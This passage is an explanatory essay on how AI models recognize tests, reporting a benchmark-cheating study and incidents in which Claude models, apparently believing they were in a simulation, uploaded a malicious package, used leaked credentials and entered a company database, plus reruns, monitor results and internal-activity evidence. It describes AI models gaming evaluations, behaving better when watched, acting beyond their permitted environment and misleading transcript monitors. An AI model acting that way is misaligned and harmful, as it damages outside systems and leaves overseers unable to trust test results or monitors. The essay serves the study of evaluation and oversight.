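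Newer models may respond more strongly to being told about a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task in which models often cheated and added one line telling them that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days, using one artificial task, and calls it very tentative. It also didn't measure how often Fable 5.2 would notice a test without being told.

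Models may also recognize tests without writing that they have. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that in about 5% of a sample of Claude Opus 4.8's training attempts, the model's internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader, although neither the task nor anything the model wrote mentioned grading.

The formula simplifies by treating recognition as yes or no. OpenAI researchers point out that models may use "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably, or go back and forth about which they are in. The researchers use a broader term, metagaming, for any reasoning about oversight or feedback from outside the scenario.

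### Mistaking the real internet for a test

A model can also mistake real use for a test. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. In each case, testers had asked the model to find a hidden piece of information by hacking into a fictional target. They told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

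The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems, all probably owned by security companies that scan new packages, installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model then used to enter that company's database. Throughout, the model described the internet as simulated in its written reasoning.

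In its first report, in July, Anthropic said that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. Its researchers had since shown other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and these copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs at only about 1% of its steps.

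The researchers also reran parts of the incident with altered evidence. In one test, they added stronger signs that the system was real when the model was about to commit to the upload. This raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs, much the same as before. When they added a message stating outright that the target was a live system on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the original upload, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

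These results make it doubtful that a sincere mistake explains everything Mythos 5 did, but they don't show that it was lying, and Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal its actions. The other incidents were different. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. An internal research model decided that it was on a replica of the whole internet, then later realized that it wasn't and stopped, but in most reruns it continued.

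One possible cause, Anthropic suggests, is that many training tasks take place in simulated environments, so models may lean toward concluding that they are in one when uncertain. If so, it is not very reassuring that a model behaves recklessly only when it thinks it is in a simulation. Suppose a model takes harmful actions in 30% of the tasks it considers simulated and in none of those it considers real. If it mistakes one real task in ten for a simulation, it will take harmful actions in 3% of real tasks.

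### More realistic tests

Testers can make their scenarios harder to distinguish from real use. In the earlier example, if the model recognized 40% of the tests instead of 80%, testers would see a failure rate of 6%, closer to the true 10%. They still wouldn't know how much to correct for the tests it did recognize.

Anthropic ran into this difficulty when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show what they would do on a real system. Anthropic notes that messages that sound like a language model wrote them can reveal that an environment is simulated.

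Realistic tests also have to cover the right situations. Anthropic's earlier tests never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real, so they could have missed the problem even if Mythos 5 could not have recognized any test.

Simulated tests are still useful for finding dangerous behavior, because a model that misbehaves in one has shown that it can. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Nobody was at risk, because a language model simulated all the systems. Passing such a test is weaker evidence of how a model would behave in real use, since the model may have passed only because it recognized the simulation.

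### Monitoring models in use

Testers can avoid the problem of realism by checking what a model does in actual use. A random sample of its work gives an unbiased estimate of its failure rate, as long as reviewers can tell when it has failed. Weather forecasters check their models the same way, but they can correct a bad forecast the next day. An agent may do damage before anyone reviews its work, so some monitors have to block actions as they happen.

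Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. New monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment caught these attempts reliably, but Anthropic built them after learning of the incidents, so this was not a severe test. A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterward, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

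Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would have made monitoring worse for the internal research model. The same monitor would probably have caught that model only because its reasoning described the harm. It seems sensible to use one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that doesn't, since each could catch cases the other misses.

Monitoring may also change the behavior it measures. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in use as a kind of grader, so a reward-seeker may behave well wherever it expects to be monitored. This good behavior is useful while the monitoring lasts, but it provides little evidence about how the model would behave unmonitored.

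### Evidence from inside the model

If researchers could tell from a model's internal activity when it recognizes a test, they could estimate the quantity missing from the formula. Suppose a model takes 1,000 tests, recognizes and passes 800, and fails 20 of the other 200. Its overall failure rate is 2%. If an internal monitor identified all 800 recognized tests, researchers could exclude them and calculate a failure rate of $20/200=10\%$. This would be a good estimate of the failure rate in real use if the remaining tests resembled real use.

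A monitor that identified only half of the recognized tests would leave 20 failures in 600 tests, a failure rate of 3.3%. That estimate is better than 2% but still far too low. Researchers also can't easily measure how many recognized tests such a monitor misses, because they have no independent record of what the model recognized.

Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing a model's internal activity and seeing whether its behavior changes. Højmark and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered the reward it earned in training, which suggests that the representation affected what the model did.

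So far, internal evidence has been less decisive about the hacking incidents. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity with its tool for translating that activity into text and with another tool that compares it to the activity that typically precedes particular words. The results weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. The first tool's text can contain fabricated details and the second tool produces only single words, so Anthropic trusts them less than the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, though those may also be misleading.

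### Systems that can't recognize a test

Weather networks don't recognize when they are being tested. GraphCast's test data may differ slightly from the data it gets in daily use, but training never rewarded it for telling the two apart. The same is true of a network that classifies moles. Both can still fail in new conditions, but forecasters and doctors can test for those failures without worrying that the network will perform better because it is being tested.

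Selection on scores affects weather networks. For instance, training on squared error rewards smoothing, but meteorologists can detect the smoothing with physical tests that weren't part of the training.

If people can check every answer they use, as they can with Lean proofs, it doesn't matter whether a language model can recognize tests. But training could still teach a model to exploit a badly written theorem statement.
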